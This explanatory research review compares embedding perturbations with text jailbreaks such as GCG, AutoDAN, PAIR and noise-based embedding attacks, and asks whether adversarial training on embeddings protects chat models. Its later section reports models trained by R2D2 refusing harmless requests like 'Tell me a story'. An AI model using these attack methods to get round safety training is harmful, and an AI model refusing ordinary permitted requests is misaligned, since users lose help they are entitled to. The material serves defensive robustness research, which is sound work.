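# Embedding perturbations and adversarial prompts: how far robustness results transfer to large language models

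## What is an embedding perturbation, and how does it differ from an adversarial prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes in a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test this training by attacking the models. Some attacks use adversarial prompts, which are text that a person wrote or a search program found to make the model misbehave. An adversarial prompt that defeats safety training is a jailbreak. Other attacks change the numbers that represent the text. Before a model can process text, it converts each piece into a vector, called an embedding, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can add another vector to it. The added vector is an embedding perturbation. The sum usually doesn't match the embedding of any piece of text.

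Researchers like embedding perturbations mainly because they take little compute to produce. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that building one text attack for use in training takes about 2,570 passes through a model, compared with 20 for an embedding attack. Much of what researchers believe about robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended under attack, is therefore based on inputs that no ordinary user could type.

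### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer cuts a request such as "Tell me a story" into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each number in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector per token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives this matrix d rows and |V| columns, where d is the length of each vector and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A request of n tokens becomes a d × n block of numbers. Everything after the look-up is arithmetic that works on any vectors of the right length, whether or not they are in the table. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, in the documentation for the model-running program vLLM, makes the same point and explains how to supply such vectors.

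Chat software wraps the request in a template, a set of extra tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's answer starts. These tokens also have embeddings.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token position. This vector is the hidden state, which some papers call an activation or a latent. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes it as a running sum: within a layer, a component called attention adds information from other positions, and then a small network adds something it computes from that position alone. Roughly,

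new hidden state = old hidden state + attention term + network term.

Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a vector inserted at one layer carries forward to all later layers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An embedding perturbation changes the embedding E(vᵢ) of token vᵢ to E(vᵢ) + δᵢ before the first layer. A latent perturbation makes the same kind of change to hidden states deeper in the model. A soft prompt leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and adds new positions to the input, filled with freely optimised vectors. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) also distinguishes between changing existing embeddings and adding new ones.

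### The two sets an attacker can search

Most studies cap the size of a perturbation δ, usually measured by its Euclidean norm, or length, ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). This cap is called the perturbation budget, ε. Embeddings in one model may be ten times longer than in another, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing their length. Xhonneux and colleagues state ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, using fractions between 0.05 and 0.1.

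With that in hand it is possible to write down what each attacker may choose from. For a request x of n tokens, the attacker on embeddings searches

T_embedding(x) = all (δ₁, …, δₙ) with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i,

that is, one small ball around each token's embedding. The attacker on text, in the simplest case, keeps the request and appends m further tokens:

T_suffix(x) = all sequences of m tokens from the vocabulary V.

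The balls are continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient, which gives the direction that most quickly makes a harmful answer more likely. The number of suffixes is finite, but there are too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ suffixes of length ten. Fu and Wang also include a wider set of text attacks, in which a person or another AI system rewrites the request itself.

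### A toy vocabulary

A model with two-dimensional embeddings and four tokens is enough to show how little the two sets have in common. Let

tell = (3, 4), story = (4, −3), joke = (5, 0), please = (−4, 3).

Each vector has length 5, so a budget of 10% of the average length gives ε = 0.5. The closest pair is "story" and "joke", at a distance of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. A ball of radius 0.5 around any token therefore contains no other token. The attacker would need a budget of 63% of the average length to turn "story" into "joke".

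In the request "tell story", adding (0.3, 0.4), a vector of length exactly 0.5, to the embedding of "story" gives the model (4.3, −2.6), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest token is still "story", so replacing the vector with the nearest token's embedding restores the original request. In this vocabulary, the original request is the only text within the budget.

Adding a word causes a different problem, because it changes the number of vectors. "Tell story" is a block of two vectors, and "Tell story please" is a block of three. Perturbing "Tell story" by any δ₁ and δ₂ still gives two vectors, however large ε is. A second conversational turn adds many more, since the model then also receives its own first answer, the template's markers and the user's next message. Software can pad every input to the same length with empty tokens, but if the empty token sits at (0, 0), replacing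 it with "please" is a shift of length 5, ten times the budget.

Neither set contains the other, then. Small balls hold infinitely many points that no text can reach, and text reaches inputs that no small perturbation can. Robustness on one set does not logically imply robustness on the other, and any link between them has to come from how trained models behave. (Two dimensions can also mislead about thousands, and how far apart real tokens lie is a matter for measurement.)

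### Noise, shared shifts and optimised perturbations

Two perturbations of the same size can have very different effects, depending on how someone chose the direction.

Embedding perturbations can be random rather than chosen. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added independent Gaussian noise to the embedding of every prompt token, let the model answer, and repeated this with fresh noise. They tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On every model, each of 100 harmful test requests got a harmful answer with at least one draw of noise. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, was therefore 100%. Two of the models complied with nearly all the requests without noise, so their results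 say little about its effect. Models like Llama-3.1-8B provide stronger evidence, since it gave a harmful answer to only 8% of the requests in twenty attempts each without noise. That comparison somewhat favors the noise attack, because some requests needed more than twenty draws.

A shared shift adds the same vector everywhere. The best-known example is a steering vector, which Akar builds by averaging the difference between a model's hidden states on two sets of texts, such as German and English ones. Adding this vector to the hidden states at each token position pushes the model towards answering in German. This is a latent perturbation, and it continues while the model writes its answer, whereas Dubey and colleagues perturb the prompt once and make no further changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also tests a shift along one fixed direction, alongside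 random noise and rotation. However, it uses "embedding" to mean a single vector for a whole text, which is taken from the model's hidden state at the last token and passed to a separate safety classifier.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a length of about σ√d, not σ, so anyone comparing a σ from one paper with an ε from another has to convert σ first. Sahoo and colleagues define σ per coordinate, on vectors of length 1, but describe σ = 0.02 as about 2% of the vector's length, or a rotation of one degree. One set of their vectors has 896 dimensions. At that size, noise that follows the definition as written has a length of about 0.6, and the rotation is closer to thirty degrees.

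An optimised perturbation uses the gradient to pick the most damaging direction. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) made Llama2-7b-chat begin its answer affirmatively for every harmful request in their test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the model. An affirmative opening is a weaker result than a useful harmful answer, and some of the outputs derailed into repeating a phrase. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes individual attacks, which optimise separate vectors for each request, from universal attacks, which optimise one set of vectors to work on all requests. Neither paper limits the size of the perturbation, so a model that resists attacks confined to an ε-ball may still fail against these.

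### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: train the model on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Its formula has two nested parts,

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an input, y is the desired output, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The inner part represents the attacker, who searches the allowed set T(x) for the change that makes the loss largest. The outer part represents the developer, who adjusts θ to make that worst-case loss small on average (E) over the training data.

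For chat models, Xhonneux and colleagues use a version in which the attacker looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Training then raises the probability of a refusal under that δ and lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The same formula describes discrete adversarial training when T(x) consists of token sequences, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) when it consists of ε-balls around the embeddings. Applying the same idea to hidden states gives latent adversarial training (LAT).

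### Attacks that end in text

Five methods of producing adversarial prompts recur in the literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. GCG leaves the request intact and appends a suffix. It improves the suffix by using gradients to find promising token swaps, trying a batch of them on the model, and keeping the best. The suffixes tend to look like gibberish, and filters that flag improbable text catch them easily. To avoid this, *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to recombine sentences and words from jailbreaks that people wrote, so the result stays readable.

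The remaining methods use a second language model as the attacker. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes PAIR as a method in which the attacking model generates a prompt, then revises it based on the target's reply. TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), extends PAIR by trying several revisions at once and discarding the poor ones. In PAP, according to the benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024), the attacking model rephrases the request using a set of persuasive strategies.

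Embedding perturbations and adversarial prompts differ in what the attacker finally submits to the model, which is modified embeddings in the first case and text in the second. Using gradients doesn't distinguish them, because GCG also uses gradients with respect to the tokens to find adversarial prompts.

### Who can perturb embeddings

*HarmBench* sorts attackers by access: some have the model's parameters, some can only send it queries, and some prepare their prompts without using the target model at all. Embedding perturbations require the first kind of access. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people with an open-source model can manipulate its tokens and embeddings directly. They don't need permission, and there is no filter or monitor between them and the model.

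Users of a commercial chatbot can usually only type text, which fills one part of the template. However, an operator who runs a model with vLLM can enable an option that lets clients send raw embeddings. The documentation advises enabling it only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the program. Models that accept images or audio also take in continuous values from outside, and Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that this exposes them to the weaknesses long known from computer vision.

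### Three meanings of transfer

The word "transfer" covers three separate claims in this literature, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

An individual attack that works on embeddings can fail badly when converted to text. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a vector that, placed before a maths problem, kept a model reasoning until it hit the length limit in all 50 test cases, against 2% without it. When they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the effect vanished, as in the toy vocabulary, and they had to alter the model's embedding matrix to trigger it from text. Akar was more successful in going from hidden states to text, by searching for a suffix that reproduces the effect of a steering vector. The match was almost perfect for answering in German, but only partial for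 suppressing refusals when a strict classifier judged the answers. These results are about attacks, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned to withstand perturbed embeddings also withstands adversarial prompts. A perturbation that stops working when rounded to the nearest token does not settle that question.

An adversarial suffix is text, so it can be tried on any language model. An embedding perturbation can't be transferred directly because embedding spaces differ between models, as Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

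That experiment also went from small models to large ones, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of family. It also doesn't test whether a finding, such as the benefit of a defence, holds at larger scale, which would require repeating the same experiment at several sizes. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and left those of 70 billion and more to future work. Comparing sizes across families can't replace such a test, because models of nearly the same size can differ widely between families. With no attack, Dubey and colleagues got harmful answers to 99% of their requests from Mistral-7B and to 8% from Llama-3.1-8B.

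## What did experiments on small text models find?

Researchers were perturbing word embeddings years before there were chat models to jailbreak, and at first they wanted better accuracy, not security. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, borrowed adversarial training from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Words don't allow tiny changes, so they perturbed the embeddings of a text classifier instead. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, their perturbation is

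r = −ε g / ‖g‖,

a single step of length ε in the direction that most quickly lowers that probability. They then trained the classifier to give the right label anyway. They also rescaled all the embeddings to a fixed spread, since the model could otherwise have made the perturbation harmless by learning very long embeddings.

On film reviews from the IMDB website, one version of the method cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise worked less well in every comparison, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. The second reason doesn't hold for the open-weight models released since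 then, because attackers can access their embedding layers.

### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn from a large body of text and that developers then fine-tune to output a label. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and RoBERTa-large about 355 million. A single gradient step only roughly approximates the worst perturbation. Several small steps come closer, but each one takes another pass forward and backward through the model. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", makes fuller use of those passes. For each batch of training texts with embeddings X, it works as follows:

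1. Start with a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ, compute the loss, and run the backward pass. This gives two gradients, one for the model's parameters and one for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, where K is the number of steps. Leave the parameters alone for now.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
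5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

The standard multi-step method, projected gradient descent (PGD), trains only on the perturbation it ends with. FreeLB trains on every point along the way, as if the batch were K times larger:

min_θ E [ (1/K) Σₜ max_{δₜ ∈ Iₜ} L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y) ], with t running from 0 to K − 1.

Here Iₜ is the set of perturbations that the search can reach in t steps without exceeding ε. The parameter gradients are "free" because the backward pass for δ yields them with almost no extra computation, though the K passes still take time.

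The limit ε applies to the perturbation of the whole text, √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) ≤ ε, not to each token separately. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each embedding moves by at most ε/10.

FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, although the FreeLB entry combined seven models for each task. In a cleaner comparison of single models, the median score over five runs on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 85.6 to 88.1.

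All of these scores count correct answers on ordinary text, so they measure generalisation, not resistance to attack. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set the security benefits aside. They did measure robustness in embedding space, as the largest rise in loss that 2,000 gradient steps could cause near each example. FreeLB gave the smallest rise on all three tasks they checked. They ran no text attacks, but they called their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who works with text, because it can alter embeddings in ways that text can't. That would be true if the embedding attacker could also do everything the text attacker can. But with a small ε, it may be unable to reach any other word, as in the toy vocabulary.

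### Attacks with real words

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested whether this kind of training helps against attacks on real text. They fine-tuned BERT with eleven defences to sort AG News items by topic (44 words on average) and to judge whether IMDB reviews are positive or negative (208 words on average). They then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with three word-substitution programs, which rank the words in a text by how much the model's answer depends on them and replace them one at a time until the label changes. TextFooler and TextBugger choose replacements from words with similar vectors, while BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts for that position.

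Earlier papers had each used their own rules for the attacker, which made their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues set four limits on attacks. An attack could try at most 50 replacements per word, and could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a review. The new text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the total number of queries to the model could not exceed 50 times the number of words. They also barred defences from using the attacker's list of synonyms.

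The table gives accuracy under attack, the percentage of texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the limit ε. Text augmentation means adding adversarial texts to the training data.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
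| Text augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

These results are good evidence that robustness can carry over from embeddings to text. FreeLB's training included no swapped words, yet it helped against all three attacks on both tasks. FreeLB++ did better than FreeLB in five of the six columns and beat text augmentation in the same five, even though augmentation requires the developer to know the attack in advance. Accuracy on unattacked news items also rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1%.

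Li and colleagues also varied ε on its own. With FreeLB, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% at ε = 0.01, 36.1% at 0.1, and 45.8% both at 1 and with no limit. Each step has length at most α, so after t steps the perturbation can be no longer than tα, and an ε above that has no effect. The number of steps therefore still limits the perturbation in FreeLB++. Under BERT-Attack, a larger ε helped PGD but not FreeLB.

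Li and colleagues suggest that a small search region leaves the model unprepared for strong attacks. The geometry of embedding space supports this, because a word swap moves the input a long way and training has to search about that far to be relevant. But training can also search too far. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit, then fell.

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that training with so many search steps that words often changed made the resulting model worse. In one example, the researchers ran about 30 steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and converted each perturbed embedding to a nearby word. A passage saying that Woods had "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". The training label stayed the same, so the model was learning to attach it to near-nonsense.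 Perturbations seem to be useful when they are long enough to resemble a word swap but not so long that they produce unrelated words.

### Smaller gains in later tests

Formento and colleagues did not find the large improvement from FreeLB++ when they tested it on short film reviews. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 13.8% to 16.4%, and under TextBugger it fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Their attacks were more permissive, accepting a similarity score of 0.5 where Li and colleagues required 0.84, which may explain part of the difference. The 51.5% on AG News therefore also depends on how much the rules let the attacker change the text.

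Formento and colleagues' own defence, SemRoDe, trains on actual word swaps. It runs an attack on a tenth of the training texts, then penalises the model when its hidden states for the altered texts, taken as a group, differ from those for the originals. Accuracy under TextFooler reached 39.0%. It was still 38.2% when the training swaps came from PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database, so training on one word-swap attack also helped against another. Embedding perturbations usually take less compute than text attacks, but generating the swaps and training on them took about a quarter of the GPU time that FreeLB++ needed. This was because the text attack ran only once, on a tenth of the data, while FreeLB++ searched again for every batch. Formento and colleagues don't expect SemRoDe to protect against embedding perturbations, which its training never includes.

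The original FreeLB also produced modest gains on film reviews. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested it on DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 19.5% under the TextFooler attack and from 20.4% to 24.6% under the PWWS attack.

Raina and colleagues also found that some apparent robustness isn't real. A word-swap attack chooses replacements by measuring how much they lower the model's confidence. If the model is nearly 100% confident about everything, its confidence hardly changes, so there is nothing to guide the search. A normalisation step in the training code accidentally caused this overconfidence, and PGD training with that step appeared to reach 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler. The researchers then rescaled the model's confidence to a normal range, let the attack find word swaps on that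 version, and tried the same swaps on the original model. Accuracy dropped to 17.7%, no better than with no defence.

Li and colleagues had noticed something similar in a defence called SAFER, which classifies many altered copies of a text and combines the results. Switching from averaging the scores to taking a majority vote raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. They attributed the gain to the attack losing access to the scores it relies on. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, so it is unknown whether its gains would hold up under their check.

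### Random noise and drift

More recent work has returned to random perturbations, this time in a model that generates text. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, trained small GPT-style models of about 27.5 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and on simple books. They never trained on perturbed embeddings. They added a penalty that discourages attention patterns in which a small change to an embedding has an unstable effect. In the one-dimensional case, the quantity to protect is

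mₜ = 1 − a · Varₜ,

where Varₜ measures how widely the values at earlier positions spread, weighted by how much position t attends to them, and a depends on the attention component's learned weights. The penalty, −log mₜ, grows without bound as mₜ approaches zero, the point at which the calculation becomes unstable.

The experiments tested two synthetic shifts. The first added independent Gaussian noise to every token embedding, with σ between 0.05 and 0.25. The second, called drift, picked one random direction for the whole text and moved each token along it by its own random amount, with σ between 1.5 and 6. The two σ values are on different scales because the noise applies to each of the embedding's 384 dimensions, while drift applies along a single direction. Noise with σ = 0.25 therefore has a length of about 0.25 × √384 ≈ 4.9, which is close to the typical size of the stronger drifts.

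The experiments measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On unperturbed Wikipedia text, it was about 15.7 with or without the penalty. The strongest noise multiplied it by 776 in the standard model and by 365 in the penalised one. The strongest drift multiplied it by 419 and 273 respectively. The improvements were larger on the simple books, where the penalty reduced the noise factor from 413 to 131. At the lowest noise level, the penalty made no clear difference on either dataset.

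Both models did very badly under noise, which these ratios don't show. Under the strongest noise, the standard model's perplexity rose 776-fold, from 15.7 to about 12,000. Guessing uniformly at random from the 8,192-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 8,192, so the standard model was worse than random guessing, and the penalised model, at about 5,700, was only somewhat better. Even the weakest noise pushed both above 800. The experiment therefore mostly compares how badly two models fail, and it leaves out perturbations small enough for the text to remain usable. The margins of error come from resampling the test text, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues tried no text attacks and left large-scale training to others.

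### FreeLB on an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied FreeLB to Llama-3-8B, a far larger model than BERT, but used the older kind of test. The model had to check facts (FEVER) and answer questions that required several pieces of evidence (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) or an understanding of social situations (SIQA). The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and a program that adds typing errors. The table shows accuracy in percent.

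| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| CSQA | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 |

FreeLB greatly improved scores under attack on two tasks and lowered them on the other two. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the transfer from embedding perturbations to attacks on tokens is "inconsistent". But there are reasons to be cautious about these results. On HotpotQA, the undefended model scored higher under attack than on clean text, which is hard to explain if the attacks worked as intended. FreeLB's gain of nearly 25 points on clean FEVER is also far larger than any of its gains on GLUE, so the runs may have differed in more than the perturbations.

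A defence that removes the dominant direction from the model's hidden states did better than FreeLB on all four tasks under attack, scoring between 70.5% and 76.3%. A hybrid system that sends each input to one of three defences scored highest, but its figures can't be compared directly with FreeLB's because it may refuse to answer, and its accuracy counts only the questions it answered. It refused 96.8% of attacked SIQA questions and scored 94.1% on the rest. The study also tested the hybrid, but not FreeLB, on jailbreak prompts.

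### Fixed labels and free-form attackers

The word-swap experiments all assume that each text has one correct label and that this label stays correct after the attack, but often it does not. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people individual word swaps in context and asked whether the meaning had survived. People at least somewhat agreed that it had for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 7% of BERT-Attack's. Because an attack usually swaps several words, the chance that every swap preserves the meaning is much lower. Hauser and colleagues estimate it at about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks and under 2% for BERT-Attack's, treating each swap as independent. Accuracy under attack therefore partly penalises models for changing their answer when the meaning has changed.

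Someone trying to jailbreak a chat model faces few of these constraints. They have no fixed label to flip, and the attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful and of some use. They don't need to stay close to an original text and can add a story, a false identity or several more turns of conversation. Li and colleagues allowed about 2,200 queries for a news item of average length, but someone running an open-weight model can make as many as their hardware allows.

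Word swaps also resemble embedding perturbations more than most jailbreaks do. If both words have the same number of tokens, a perturbation with a large enough ε would reproduce the swap, but no ε is large enough to reproduce an added suffix or conversation turn, because these add tokens. The best evidence from small models that embedding training protects against text attacks therefore comes from the attacks that most resemble the perturbations used in training.

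## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect a large model against adversarial prompts?

FreeLB trained a classifier to give the same label when its input embeddings were perturbed. A chat model has no fixed label, so Xhonneux and colleagues had to decide what counts as a failure before adapting the idea to jailbreaks. They trained on triples of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ that an attacker would want, and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

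### The inner attack and the three losses

FreeLB's attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. This suits a chat model less well, because a perturbation can prevent a refusal by turning the output into gibberish, which harms nobody. CAT therefore uses an attack that targets ŷ. The search takes ten steps within the limit ε, each following the sign of the gradient of log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ).

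With δ now standing for the result of that search, CAT adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average of

− log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log f_θ(y_u | x_u),

leaving out the weights on the three terms. The first term is the "toward" loss, which falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack. The second is the "away" loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third is the utility loss, computed without any perturbation on an ordinary request x_u and a good answer y_u from UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues.

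The away loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. In early runs it dominated training, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff below which further decreases in the loss count for only a thousandth as much. They also used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

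Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It adapts preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let θ₀ be the original model's parameters, and define

h = log [f_θ(y | x + δ) / f_θ₀(y | x)] − log [f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) / f_θ₀(ŷ | x)].

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant. Here h measures how far training has shifted probability from the harmful answer to the refusal, compared with the original model on the unperturbed request. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be e² ≈ 7.4 times its original value. The loss penalises overshooting this target as well as undershooting it, which greatly reduces the pressure on the model to refuse everything.

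### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models. They report an ε of at most 0.1 of the average embedding length, but their table of settings lists 0.3 for CAT on the two smallest models. They then attacked each model with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, none of which they had used in training. Because GCG is slow, they used only 40 requests from the HarmBench test set. Each request therefore changes the measured attack success rate (ASR) by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured ASR of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

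The table gives ASR in percent. The last column is the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. R2D2 is an older method that trains on text attacks.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma (2B) | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma (2B) | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
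| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama2-7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama2-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

(The paper's own table labels the defended Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of settings both describe it as CAT.)

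CAT reduced GCG's success rate on all five models, usually by a lot, so training on perturbed embeddings did protect against a text attack. The protection was much less reliable against PAIR, which rewrites the request. After CAT, PAIR succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and still got harmful answers from Mistral on 77.5% of requests.

After CAT, Zephyr resisted PAIR far better than Mistral, which it was built from. Zephyr's ε was somewhat larger (0.075 instead of 0.05), but some of its resistance may come from having become more likely to refuse in general. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions asked in chat form, while the CAT version of Mistral refused 20.

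Results from two other attacks support the main finding. The first fits a prompt template and a suffix to the model being attacked, and its success rate on Phi-3-Mini fell from 100% to 0% after training with either CAT or CAPO. The second puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. Its success rate on the same model fell from 85% to 0% with CAT and to 17.5% with CAPO.

None of this made the models safe from embedding attacks in general. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit ε, the embedding attack broke every model they had trained. The models had learned to withstand small perturbations, but they also withstood many text attacks that lie well outside the ε-balls. A later section explains Fu and Wang's theory of why this happens.

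### The cost compared with R2D2

R2D2, from the *HarmBench* paper, uses the same three losses as CAT but trains on suffixes found by GCG. It needs more compute than CAT almost entirely because of this search. R2D2 runs five rounds of GCG for each example. Each round uses 512 forward passes to test candidate suffixes, plus one more forward pass and one backward pass, which gives the 2,570 passes mentioned earlier (5 × 513 + 5). CAT uses 20 passes, one forward and one backward for each of its ten steps.

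Over a whole training run, R2D2 takes 165.6 million passes, CAT 234,000 and CAPO 552,960. R2D2 therefore takes about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. One update of Mistral's parameters took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding methods, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

Even ten steps may be more than necessary. In a trial on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues used a single step of length ε instead, and GCG's attack success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version of CAPO.

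R2D2's extra computation did give complete protection against GCG, the attack it trains on, and against AutoDAN. But PAIR still succeeded on 60% of requests according to the results table, or 40% according to the text. Training on real text attacks therefore does not guarantee protection against other text attacks.

### The same fine-tuning without perturbations

Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests and refusals might make it more robust even without perturbed embeddings. To check this, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO's training on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the perturbation δ set to zero. GCG's attack success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a difference of one request out of 40 in each case. With perturbations, it had fallen by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini. Another preference method, NPO, did no better without perturbations.

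This control is the best reason to think the perturbations cause the effect. But it covers only the two smallest models, one attack and CAPO's loss. There is no matching control for CAT, whose away loss pushes harder against harmful answers, or for PAIR.

### Over-refusal and polite requests

Researchers usually use the chat template for safety tests but not for knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can therefore look both safe and capable. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote their 40 harmless requests to detect such models, and sent them with the chat template. The requests, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", are blunt commands like those in HarmBench.

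The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same change of tone got it to comply with a harmful request. Training had apparently taught it to refuse based on a request's style as well as its harmfulness. Among the models trained on perturbed embeddings, the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini did worst, answering 65%.

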